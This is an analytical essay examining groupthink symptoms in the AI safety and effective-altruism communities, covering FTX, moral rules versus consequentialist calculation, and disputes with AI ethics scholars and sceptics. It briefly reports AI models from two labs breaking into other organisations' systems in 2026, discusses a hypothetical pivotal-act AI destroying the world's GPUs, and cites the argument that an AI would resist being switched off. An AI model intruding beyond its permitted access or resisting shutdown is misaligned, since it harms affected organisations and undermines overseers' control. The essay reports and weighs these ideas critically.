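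Somebody would very probably have built powerful AI eventually, but safety researchers appear to have helped it arrive sooner, and the case for safety-minded companies building it depends on that speedup being negligible. The case also assumes that careful developers are much safer, which is harder to believe after the summer of 2026, when models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. A less careful company might have had worse accidents and hidden them, so this premise may still be true, but the difference in safety seems smaller than supporters had hoped.

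Some safety research requires frontier models, but that is a reason to give researchers access to them and does not by itself justify another competitor. Although Marks works at Anthropic, he thinks accelerating a preferred AI developer is very unlikely to be the best choice for someone who wants to improve the world. He recommended outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, government institutes, and the safety teams inside the companies. The premise about influence has the best support because rivals copied Anthropic's safety framework, but Anthropic could not persuade them to accept a duty to pause.

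Collective rationalization is **partly present**. OpenAI's staff gave safety reasons for projects that mainly improved its products, and at least one colleague warned them about this. Anthropic had itself warned of the danger of acceleration, yet it repeatedly relaxed its conditions and dropped its main promise before that promise had ever forced it to pause training. However, Anthropic did more than dismiss the warning. It published its reasons for each change, held back its first chatbot to its own disadvantage, and strengthened its safeguards when its policy required it. Competition and honest disagreement about how AI will develop also explain most of the record about as well as a shared need to avoid doubt does.

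## Does belief in a good cause excuse bad conduct?

People who think they are preventing the end of the world have an unusually strong reason to excuse their own behaviour. Janis called one symptom of groupthink belief in the group's inherent morality, meaning that members take their goodness for granted and stop asking whether their plans are right. To find this symptom in the AI safety community, a critic has to show that confidence in the cause kept people from asking ethical questions. Evidence of wrongdoing is not enough, because Nixon's advisers did wrong and this was the one symptom Janis did not find among them.

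### The arithmetic of a vast future

Longtermists often compare actions by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that if humanity survives, the Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion (10^16) more lives.

Suppose a fundraiser can steal a large sum and give it to a project that he thinks will lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. One billionth of 10^16 future lives is 10 million, so he calculates that the theft saves 10 million lives on average. If it also wipes out the savings of 100,000 people, that loss looks trivial to him. He could justify a lie or a small war in the same way.

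A side-constraint is a rule that forbids certain acts however much good they would do. Such a rule would stop him, because someone who accepts "do not steal" as a side-constraint rules out theft without doing the multiplication.

Uncertainty also undermines his reasoning, because nobody can measure a change of one in a billion in the risk of extinction. Suppose he has a one in ten chance of being caught, and the scandal would discredit the project's whole field and raise the risk by 20 in a billion. On average, the theft would then raise the risk by 1.1 in a billion (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1), an expected loss of 11 million lives. Because the number of future people is so large, the theft can look wonderful or terrible depending on guesses he cannot check.

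The scandal in this example damages reputation, which can happen even when nobody commits a crime. In experiments published in 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found that people put more trust in someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save several. A movement that needs the trust of donors, officials and other scientists therefore has a practical reason to keep to ordinary morality. But if a thief is sure that he will never be caught and that his estimates are right, only the side-constraint would still stop him.

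*Deontic fictionalism* compares three ways to accept such a rule. A consequentialist can treat rights as a reliable rule of thumb, act as if rights were fundamental without believing it, or somehow come to believe it because the belief has good effects. The essay favors the rule of thumb. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* goes further and recommends that consequentialists turn themselves into people whom the rules really bind. A critic objected that the proposal does not explain how to make the change irrevocable. Other people would also struggle to distinguish someone who had changed from someone who followed common morality only to seem trustworthy.

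### What members say they believe

In the surveys that Cremer cited, 69 percent of effective altruists favoured consequentialism in 2014 and 2015, 64 percent in 2017 and 81 percent in 2019. The rise after 2017 probably does not mean that members became more consequentialist, because the share who chose none of the three main theories fell from about a quarter in 2017 to about a tenth in 2019. Among those who chose consequentialism, deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) or virtue ethics, about nine in ten chose consequentialism in every survey.

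By the same calculation, about a third of the philosophers in Cremer's comparison were consequentialists. In a larger survey of philosophers in 2020, 31 percent favored consequentialism, 32 percent deontology and 37 percent virtue ethics.

Calling oneself a consequentialist reveals little about how one will behave. In 2018, Kahane, Everett and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that separates two attitudes consequentialism combines. One is impartial beneficence, the willingness to make sacrifices for strangers as readily as for friends. The other is instrumental harm, the belief that it can be right to hurt an innocent person to help several others. In the general public, the two were only weakly related. People who scored high on beneficence tended to be more empathetic, while those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to have more psychopathic traits.

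Effective altruists are likely to score high on beneficence, since many of them give away large parts of their income. The membership surveys cannot show how many would also accept harm to innocent people. Fewer still would act on that belief. The surveys also cover the whole movement, not just AI safety. Most members surveyed hold a theory that permits harmful means in principle, so the other rules they follow matter a great deal.

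### Bankman-Fried and his bets

As a student at MIT, Sam Bankman-Fried had lunch with William MacAskill, who suggested that he could do a lot of good by earning a high salary and giving most of it away. Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. He let Alameda take FTX customers' deposits, and spent the money on trading, investments, property, politicians and charity. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put the customers' losses at $8 billion.

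Eight months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried on a podcast about an imaginary bet with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would take the bet and keep taking it. Each round raises the expected value by 2 percent, because 0.51 × 2 is 1.02. But after ten rounds, the chance of having 1,024 Earths is about one in 840, and otherwise nothing is left.

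Part of his view was sensible: a donor has more reason to take financial risks than someone who spends money on himself. A second billion dollars adds little to a rich man's comfort, but it might save almost as many lives as the first. That is a reason to risk one's own fortune, but FTX's customers had not agreed to any bet, and most of them needed their savings for ordinary purposes.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been in a relationship with Bankman-Fried, testified against him under a plea agreement. She said he called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that view. She also said that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal over time. Prosecution witnesses have reasons to shift blame, but she was confessing to serious crimes of her own, and her account agrees with what he had told Cowen in public.

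Bankman-Fried himself undermined this explanation. A few days after the collapse, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in a private exchange whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, and he largely agreed. He later said his answer referred to corporate public relations. If he was only pretending to care about ethics, he was an ordinary fraudster, and his case would reveal little about how sincere believers behave.

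At Sam Bankman-Fried's sentencing, his lawyers pointed out that FTX's customers would probably be repaid through the bankruptcy. Judge Kaplan answered that a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas and wins does not deserve a shorter sentence for using his winnings to repay what he stole.

### Where the money went and who had been warned

Bankman-Fried's charity launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. Its staff hoped to give away as much as $1 billion in the first year, and by September they had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX sources. The Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million and said after the collapse that it would return the money. FTX and Alameda had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. The managers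 of the bankruptcy sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay creditors.

Charlotte Alter reported in Time in March 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had repeatedly warned leaders of effective altruism about him, starting in 2018. Many of Alameda's staff left that year after a dispute with him. Some told the leaders, including MacAskill, that he was dishonest, kept poor accounts and resisted normal controls. According to Alter's sources, the leaders treated this as a quarrel between business partners. The warnings concerned the same faults that made the later fraud at FTX possible, though they could not have revealed the fraud itself because FTX did not exist yet.

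In March 2022, MacAskill offered to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was thinking about buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, according to text messages that later became evidence in a lawsuit. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making the long-term future go well. Musk had asked about Bankman-Fried himself, but MacAskill supported his endorsement by describing the cause Bankman-Fried was dedicated to.

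Effective Ventures, the movement's main charity and the parent body of several of its organisations, later hired the law firm Mintz to investigate whether its staff or trustees had known about the fraud. Mintz found no evidence that any of them had. However, Effective Ventures chose and paid the firm, did not publish the full report, and could only ask about its own people. Britain's Charity Commission, which is independent, examined the British branch and found that its trustees had acted properly to protect its money. Effective Ventures repaid about $27 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Neither inquiry was intended to explain why the earlier warnings had made so little difference.

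Investors with no interest in altruism also trusted Bankman-Fried. Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, and Temasek, which invests for the government of Singapore, put large sums into FTX and lost them. They could ask to see more of the business than a grantmaker could, and they had good reason to look for fraud. Effective altruists could therefore have missed the fraud without being especially blind to it.

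### Cowen's objection

Two days after the bankruptcy, Cowen wrote that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the danger to the fund, despite being as close to it as anyone could be. He doubted that they could predict far more distant and complicated risks to humanity. He thought many of those risks came from "hubris and human frailty", and that talent and good institutions would reduce them more than finer predictions would.

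The objection is weaker as a point about forecasting, because judging whether one businessman is lying is a different skill from judging whether an AI system could escape control. A doctor who is fooled by a swindler may still be good at diagnosing cancer. The Future Fund's staff also had no access to FTX's accounts.

They did not need to see FTX's accounts to know that cryptocurrency exchanges often fail. In 2013, Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin found that 18 of the 40 Bitcoin exchanges they studied had already closed. The industry had matured by 2022, but a careful forecaster would still have given FTX a substantial chance of collapsing within a few years. Some grantees had left jobs or hired staff relying on promised money, and the fund had no reserve to protect them. So Cowen was right about planning. People who specialise in rare disasters let a large part of their field depend on one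 young company in a volatile industry. Some of the organisations survived only because other donors, including Open Philanthropy, offered emergency grants.

### One man's fraud or a shared norm?

Four people carried out the fraud or helped to conceal it. Ellison and two FTX executives, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty. For a time the four shared a luxury apartment in the Bahamas with other colleagues, and several of them had come to the company through effective altruism. They resembled the small, cohesive group Janis described much more than the movement did. Ellison's testimony suggests that appeals to the greater good weakened an ordinary objection to stealing within this group.

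If the whole movement had shared that norm, some members would probably have defended the fraud, or at least hesitated to condemn it. The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. MacAskill wrote that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned" the movement's principles. Condemning fraud is easy after a disaster, but some organisations also gave money back, which was a real financial loss.

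A milder version of the charge fits the evidence better. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that the alignment community treats donations, veganism and other sacrifices as evidence that a person deserves trust. He calls altruism and integrity "two very different things" and gives as the dramatic example Bankman-Fried, a vegan who had promised to give away nearly everything he earned. These facts were good evidence that he wanted to help, or to appear to, but no evidence about whether he kept honest accounts. MacAskill made the same inference from altruism to integrity in his reply to Musk.

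One participant in the debate that Ngo started blamed utilitarianism for FTX but not for OpenAI. She attributed OpenAI's history to strategic disagreements, a wish for importance or money, and a belief that powerful AI was inevitable. That distinction seems fair, because a man at FTX used a moral theory to justify breaking a rule against theft that almost everyone accepts. The people at OpenAI disagreed about what would happen, and no equally clear rule applied to them.

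### Warnings from inside

Prominent members had warned for years against letting the end justify the means. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that evolution had shaped people to seek power while sincerely believing that they sought it for the good of the group. He argued that people who conclude they should seize power for everyone's benefit should therefore distrust that conclusion. He thought people should keep to the rule that the end doesn't justify the means, even if a perfectly rational machine might weigh each case separately.

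The philosopher Peter Singer, whose utilitarian writings helped inspire effective altruism, warned in 2021 that if people treated preventing extinction as humanity's overriding concern, they could use that goal to justify almost anything, as Lenin and Stalin had used the promise of a communist future. He added that he did not think any current advocate would support atrocities.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, while he was advising the Future Fund. He wrote that calculations that justify harm by its good results are almost never correct in practice, and that harm may be wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. In September, Holden Karnofsky published *EA Is About Maximization, and Maximization Is Perilous*. He argued that maximizing any one thing is dangerous for people who are unsure what to maximize, because everything else they value is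 likely to suffer. He thought most effective altruists behaved well, but he credited their moderation and good sense rather than the movement's core ideas, which he warned against accepting without reservation.

FTX collapsed about ten weeks later. Karnofsky had identified the weakness that Ellison would describe in court, though he did not accuse anybody, so his essay was not a prediction. These warnings are also strong evidence against the symptom in its pure form. Kennedy's advisers hardly discussed whether invading Cuba was right, whereas leaders of effective altruism published books and essays about how their own ideas could lead people to do wrong.

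However, the warnings were all general. They were against doing harm for the greater good, and none was about whether the movement's richest donor was doing it. MacAskill could believe everything in his book and still discount complaints about someone he knew and admired. General principles are easy to agree with because agreeing doesn't require accusing anyone, and a group that questions its ethics only in the abstract can still assume its friends are good.

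### The pivotal act

Some of the AI safety community's most drastic thinking about how to achieve its goal concerns the "pivotal act", the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's term for a single step that would permanently prevent an AI catastrophe. A small group would build an AI system just capable and safe enough to carry out one task that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. By about 2016 the institute had moved towards this idea from its earlier plan for an AI that would look after humanity in general.

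In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky used the example of an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He meant it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the system would have to be, and said he was not recommending it. He also wrote that the acts he knew of were all outside what the public would find acceptable to discuss.

Two researchers close to him objected. Andrew Critch had argued in April 2022 that a company which planned to shut down its rivals by force would frighten them into racing and could not expect governments to leave it alone. It would also need staff who were comfortable with such a plan. He accepted that the world might need a decisive change to become safe, but he argued that many institutions could make that change together and openly, and thought it a fallacy to conclude that one group had to do it alone. In June, Paul Christiano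 called the notion misguided and argued that safe AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for instance by speeding up safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly.

Bostrom and two colleagues had described a further problem, the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 groups could each carry out a drastic act that would in fact be harmful, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 percent. Because one mistaken group is enough to cause the harm, each group should be much more reluctant to act than its own estimate suggests.

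A plan deserves suspicion if its proponents expect the public to reject it, particularly if they describe it only through stand-in examples. But the pivotal act has remained an idea. Critics within the community argued against it publicly, and Yudkowsky has since focused on asking governments for an international ban. In a 2023 essay for Time, he wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke such a ban. Many readers found this shocking, but he was proposing that states enforce a treaty, which the public can debate, unlike a secret act by a laboratory.

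Less dramatic tactics may receive less thought. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* considers how safety advocates might have cut off money and computing power from Musk's company xAI, which the essay's writer regards as irresponsible. It suggests that they could have tried to persuade investors and chip makers "or to defame xAI", and does not discuss whether a smear campaign would be wrong. This is one writer's aside in a long essay about what might have been, so it is poor evidence about the community. But it does show how easily a writer who is thinking only about results can include a harmful option in a list of strategies.

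### Do rules resist self-deception?

Since FTX, members have argued about whether firm rules would protect them better than careful calculation. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, discusses two cases in *What Deontological Bars?* Some people who want to pause AI suspect that supporting even the most careful AI company breaks a moral rule. Some people who work with the companies suspect that mass campaigns break one too, which may need crude slogans, allies such as Steve Bannon, and a constant effort to keep violent people out.

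Alexander began with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. A would-be assassin may be wrong about the consequences. Even if he is right, far more people believe they can foresee such consequences than can, so the only stable arrangement is for everyone to follow the rule, including the few who are right.

He then tried to find a general principle behind such rules. "Act as everyone should act" would require Ukraine to abolish its army, which would be disastrous if Russia kept its own. "Don't be the first to break a working norm" avoids that problem but would permit him to mislead his readers, because bloggers already mislead people all the time. He settled on a compromise, that people should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that following it means cooperating while an enemy does not.

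By this test, Alexander thought neither side in the AI debate was currently breaking a rule. He admitted that his reasoning about the companies would also excuse a concentration camp guard who took the job to be slightly less brutal than his colleagues. That is a serious defect, because the case for a safety-minded company has the same structure. Ngo rejects the excuse altogether. He holds that two groups who take part in something harmful are both responsible, even if it would have happened without either one.

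*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* proposes that a rule should depend on what the person thinks he is doing. An engineer who believes his employer has an 80 percent chance of ending the world would then break the rule by working there, while a colleague who puts the chance near zero would not. Blame does depend partly on what a person believes, but the proposal would also reward the engineer for persuading himself that the danger was small.

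#### The 2026 exchange

Ngo objects to weighing consequences mainly because it leaves too much room for wishful thinking. The future could go in so many ways that an ambitious researcher can nearly always find a scenario in which his preferred project helps. Ngo compares these arguments to that of a fund manager who admits that the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. Each investor's success depends on what thousands of similar investors decide, and they all make the bubble bigger while they wait.

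In the discussion that followed his posts in 2026, one participant doubted that rules would help much. People can look for loopholes in a rule, but they can also choose a rule that suits them. Everyone in a group may praise integrity while disagreeing about what it demands. Some think honesty means never telling a lie, while others think it means making sure people have an accurate picture of everything important. They also disagree about whether any rule forbids work on AI capabilities.

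Another participant replied that rules become harder to change once a community has formed around them. A member who abandons a shared rule has to do so in front of everyone. A consequentialist who decides that he must, after all, join an AI company can say he is responding to new evidence, and may believe it, because the evidence does change all the time.

A third person thought most of the difficulty was imaginary. He thought the community's clever strategies had done worse than the ordinary morality taught to five-year-olds would have, which meant saying what was true and not helping to build the thing they feared. Somebody else pointed out that followers of other moral codes have a poor record too. Many of Jeremy Bentham's opponents defended practices that now seem evil, and Thomas Carlyle attacked utilitarian economists partly because they opposed slavery.

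The economist Bryan Caplan had made a similar distinction on Econlib in 2014. People who want to think well of themselves can relax their principles, or they can keep strict principles and adjust their beliefs about the facts. A utilitarian can easily live up to a demanding theory if he persuades himself that his skiing holidays maximise human welfare. Rules mainly prevent the second kind of cheating, because "do not lie" applies whatever the facts about the far future are.

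Keeping a rule can also be self-serving. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* describes an opponent of AI who takes pride in seeking the truth and wonders whether to write misleading articles about AI and the Amazon rainforest. He would gain almost nothing personally, and he could no longer see himself as a truth-seeker. His bias therefore favours keeping the rule, so the usual warning about corrupt motives does not apply. The argument is sound about his motives, but the articles would still mislead people, and readers who found out would have reason to distrust him about AI too.

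Jan Kulveit thinks rewards gradually shift most people's beliefs, and he doubted that either rules or calculation would be enough. He thought people who resist by constantly reminding themselves of catastrophe may develop an unhealthy state of mind that is also bad for research. He would rather change the incentives than rely on people to make sacrifices.

People in the exchange argued mostly from experience, and nobody produced data on whether rule-followers in the field behaved better. But one clear advantage of rules is that other people can check whether someone followed them. A colleague can find out whether someone lied or took a customer's deposit, but cannot inspect that person's private estimate of the risk of extinction. This advantage disappears when the rule is vague. "Do not advance AI capabilities", for example, was hard to enforce because researchers disagreed about which work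 counted.

Someone also has to check that people behave honestly. FTX's published terms already promised customers that their deposits belonged to them, but the company lacked an effective board, reliable accounts and staff with the power to stop Bankman-Fried. John Ray, who took over the bankrupt company, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. A firmer belief in honesty among effective altruists might have changed Ellison's decisions, but an ordinary finance department would probably have protected the customers better.

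### Grading the symptom

Belief in the group's inherent morality is **partly present**. The best evidence comes from Bankman-Fried's inner circle, which financed AI safety work but did little of it, and from leaders of effective altruism who had specific complaints about his honesty but kept vouching for him. They may have done so because they trusted his cause, but his wealth may also explain it. Professional investors who did not share the cause made the same mistake. AI safety researchers argued openly about the pivotal act and which rules bind them, so they did question the group's morality.

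## How do AI safety researchers describe their outside critics?

People who are sure their cause is good may find it hard to believe that anyone could oppose it for good reasons. Janis counted stereotypes of outsiders as a symptom of groupthink because they stop a group from taking its opponents seriously. Two groups of outsiders have persistently criticised the AI safety community. AI ethics scholars, who study present harms of AI such as discrimination, labour abuses and concentrated power, think the community worries about the wrong dangers. Machine-learning sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI or to catastrophe.

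A stereotype here means a description of a critic that takes the place of an answer to the critic's argument. Suppose a critic says that language models will never do arithmetic reliably. Someone might reply, "He said that about the last four models, and each time the next one could do the sums he had set." This is harsh, but it isn't a stereotype, because it answers his claim with something anyone can check. The reply "He's bitter because nobody funds his own approach" is a stereotype even if it is true, because it doesn't address whether models can do arithmetic. A polite remark can also be a stereotype if people use it as a reason not to reply.

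### The objections of AI ethics scholars

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm in American hospitals recommended extra care for Black patients less often than for equally sick white patients, because it used past spending as a measure of need.

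The best-known objection to AI safety from AI ethics is what Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The argument is that money, talent and attention are limited, so whatever is devoted to preventing an unlikely future catastrophe is unavailable to the people AI is hurting now, many of whom are already disadvantaged. Ethics scholars made this objection loudly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of frontier AI for six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, these scholars complained that the letter gave too much weight to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. The letter cited a paper by Gebru, Emily Bender and others as evidence of danger, but Gebru and Bender blamed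 the companies' present conduct rather than any future machine intelligence.

Another objection concerns who decides what "safety" means. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) examine the AI companies' safety frameworks. Nearly all the promises in these frameworks concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for racial discrimination, so a model that disadvantaged Black applicants for housing or jobs would never trigger one. Silva and Oduro mention two exceptions, from the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere.

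These objections are serious, and the distraction argument can be partly tested. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people news about either existential risk or present harms. Reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about present harms, and they remained more worried about present harms than about existential risk. This is good evidence about public opinion, but research budgets may work differently, because money spent on one problem can't be spent on the other.

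### How safety researchers have answered them

Silva and Oduro quote two answers given to journalists in 2023. When an interviewer for *Democracy Now!* asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks described in the paper over which Gebru lost her job at Google. He said that AI smarter than people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

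Tegmark and Hinton ranked the problems and said nothing about the people who study them, so neither remark is a stereotype. Tegmark's answer is still poor, because by the same reasoning cancer and war would not deserve attention either. He also assumes that extinction is likely enough to outweigh harms that are certain, which the ethics scholars dispute. Hinton at least acknowledged that bias is a threat.

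Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI for a period, came closer to caricature. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a talk he gave in November 2022. A few months earlier, Aaronson had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, Aaronson (2023) wrote that the ethics camp worried about "bias, misinformation, and corporate greed" and the alignment camp about "the destruction of all life on earth". He thought both were reaching the same "neo-Luddite" conclusion, that generative AI ought to be shut down. The label is dismissive, but he applied it to both camps and also argued against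 their conclusion.

The clearest example of a stereotype comes from an unnamed commenter in *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community*, a discussion on LessWrong. The commenter described "Timnit Gebru and friends" as "a tiny corner of the internet" and "probably not worth engaging with", saying that Gebru's group considered themselves the opponents of rationalists and people in technology. The description was explicitly a reason not to reply, and it was wrong, since Gebru's papers are among the most cited in AI ethics.

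Other participants disagreed. One argued that safety and ethics groups already agreed on much and would reduce more risks by cooperating. Christopher King posted letters he had written to Gebru and Bender. He praised their paper on the dangers of large language models, told Gebru that he valued her research even where he disagreed with it, and said he was sad that people in his community had treated her harshly. His apology is also some evidence that this happened.

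Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum show a similar range. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors* notes that Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others are growing more hostile to effective altruism, but says that they do great work and ought to be natural allies. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, a response to a Vox article that urged the two fields to cooperate, argues that they have little in common because they are solving such different problems. Ethics scholars could accept this reason for working separately without feeling insulted.

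Safety researchers also have a substantive objection, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". Engineers can't easily turn a demand for justice or inclusion into a change in how they train a model, so they may find ethics scholars' recommendations hard to use. Ethics scholars can reply that some remedies, such as not selling the system, require no change to the model. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised a well-known statement on extinction, gave considerable space to fairness and the distribution of AI's benefits in his 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.

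### What the publication record can show

A few quotations can't show how common an attitude is, so researchers have looked for the divide in published papers. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 terms from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classed an author as a safety or ethics specialist if all the matching terms in that author's papers came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. Then they mapped which of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had written together.

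They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one camp, compared with about half if the specialists had chosen their partners at random. But the percentages they give for each camp and for the whole network match a calculation that leaves out the mixed authors, who had written on both subjects and made up 51 percent of the regular authors on the map. The 83.1 percent therefore seems to cover only collaborations between specialists.

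Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety specialist and each ethics specialist. They found the best-connected 1 percent of authors on 58 percent of these chains and concluded that the link between the fields is fragile and depends on a few people. But when they kept the network and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. This weakens their conclusion, because it means that most of the concentration arises from a few people in any field having many co-authors. The length of the chains is better evidence that the fields are separate, since only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

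*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, some of which came from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By this measure, 95.4 percent of the papers were "disengaged". Another 72 placed the fields side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 (26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers) confronted the other field.

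Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether anyone refused. A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise counts as disengaged if it never mentions discrimination, even if its authors admire the people who study it. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

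Safety papers and ethics papers differ more than fourfold in their use of confrontation, so the gap is probably real. But a confrontational paper usually argues with the other side rather than insulting it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples include the objection that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that many systems in use don't have. Reviewers and editors remove most insults before publication, and their study left out social media and LessWrong, where people are ruder.

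Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers needs similar caution. Of 69,290 papers, they classified 2,182 as safety papers, of which 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Each paper could have only one label, and their definition of AI ethics included research on discrimination, so most papers about race would have counted as ethics papers whatever safety researchers thought of the subject. Silva and Oduro also found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and researchers who measure only models will rarely meet people whom models have harmed. This finding is more informative than the count of papers mentioning race, because nothing in the definition of safety required automated measurements.

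*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review by the same pair as the 2026 study, contradicts some ethics scholars' stereotype that safety research is mainly about the end of the world. Among the 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers it covered, the largest group dealt with errors caused by noisy or unusual data. But the search included any AI paper with words such as "robust" in its title, abstract or keywords, so many of the papers came from engineers with no ties to the community that critics accuse of groupthink.

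Finding out what researchers think of one another requires asking them. Co-authorship shows who works together and citations suggest who has read whom, but neither explains why two people do not work together. A safety researcher may not cite an ethics paper because she holds it in contempt, has never heard of it, or finds it irrelevant to her experiment. She may also cite a paper to attack it, which is partly why Roytburg and Miller avoided using citations.

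Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked about this in *Studying People to Study AI*, although their main subject was research with human participants. They surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than those who study AI's social effects or its governance. One technical student thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, and suspected the safety community was prejudiced against traditional academia. A governance researcher said of a conference meant for both fields that "the safety groups have money and presence". Others thought the two sides wanted the same things. A philosopher who had trouble finding collaborators blamed a lack of contacts rather than hostility. Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through that conference, so the participants are probably friendlier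 to the other side than most researchers are.

### Replies to the machine-learning sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the most prominent sceptic. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people have a drive to dominate because they evolved in social groups, and that an AI system would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. Stuart Russell answered in a public exchange on Facebook that a robot told to fetch the coffee needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Safety researchers call this "instrumental convergence", the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. LeCun replied that competent engineers would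 add safeguards as they noticed problems.

Each side stated the other's position and answered it. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio did the same in a public debate with LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto in June 2023. Exchanges on Twitter were more heated. In April 2023, LeCun accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of scaremongering that was already hurting people, and Yudkowsky called it silly to deny that building superhuman AI put lives at risk.

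Some safety researchers have given sceptics or their arguments unflattering labels. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* sorts the arguments under headings such as "Denial" and "Deflection". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went further in a 2021 paper, *AI Risk Denialism*, whose title invites comparison with climate change denial. Both men also listed and discussed the objections, but the labels may still have discouraged readers from taking the sceptics seriously, since few people look for valid points in the arguments of someone called a "denier".

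Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks alone will not produce reliable intelligence. In 2022, Scott Alexander took prompts that Marcus had published as examples of an older language model's mistakes and tried them on a newer model, which got many of them right. Marcus answered that fixing particular mistakes does not show that a model understands anything, and Alexander replied again. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI, made a public bet with Marcus in 2024 about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus also signed the pause letter of March 2023, so someone can doubt current methods without opposing AI safety.

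#### Do sceptics disagree because they haven't read the arguments?

A milder way to dismiss sceptics is to say that they don't know the subject. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, two thirds of them from academics and about a tenth from safety researchers. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63 percent had at most heard of it. In the abstract, Field wrongly writes that only 21 percent had heard of the term.

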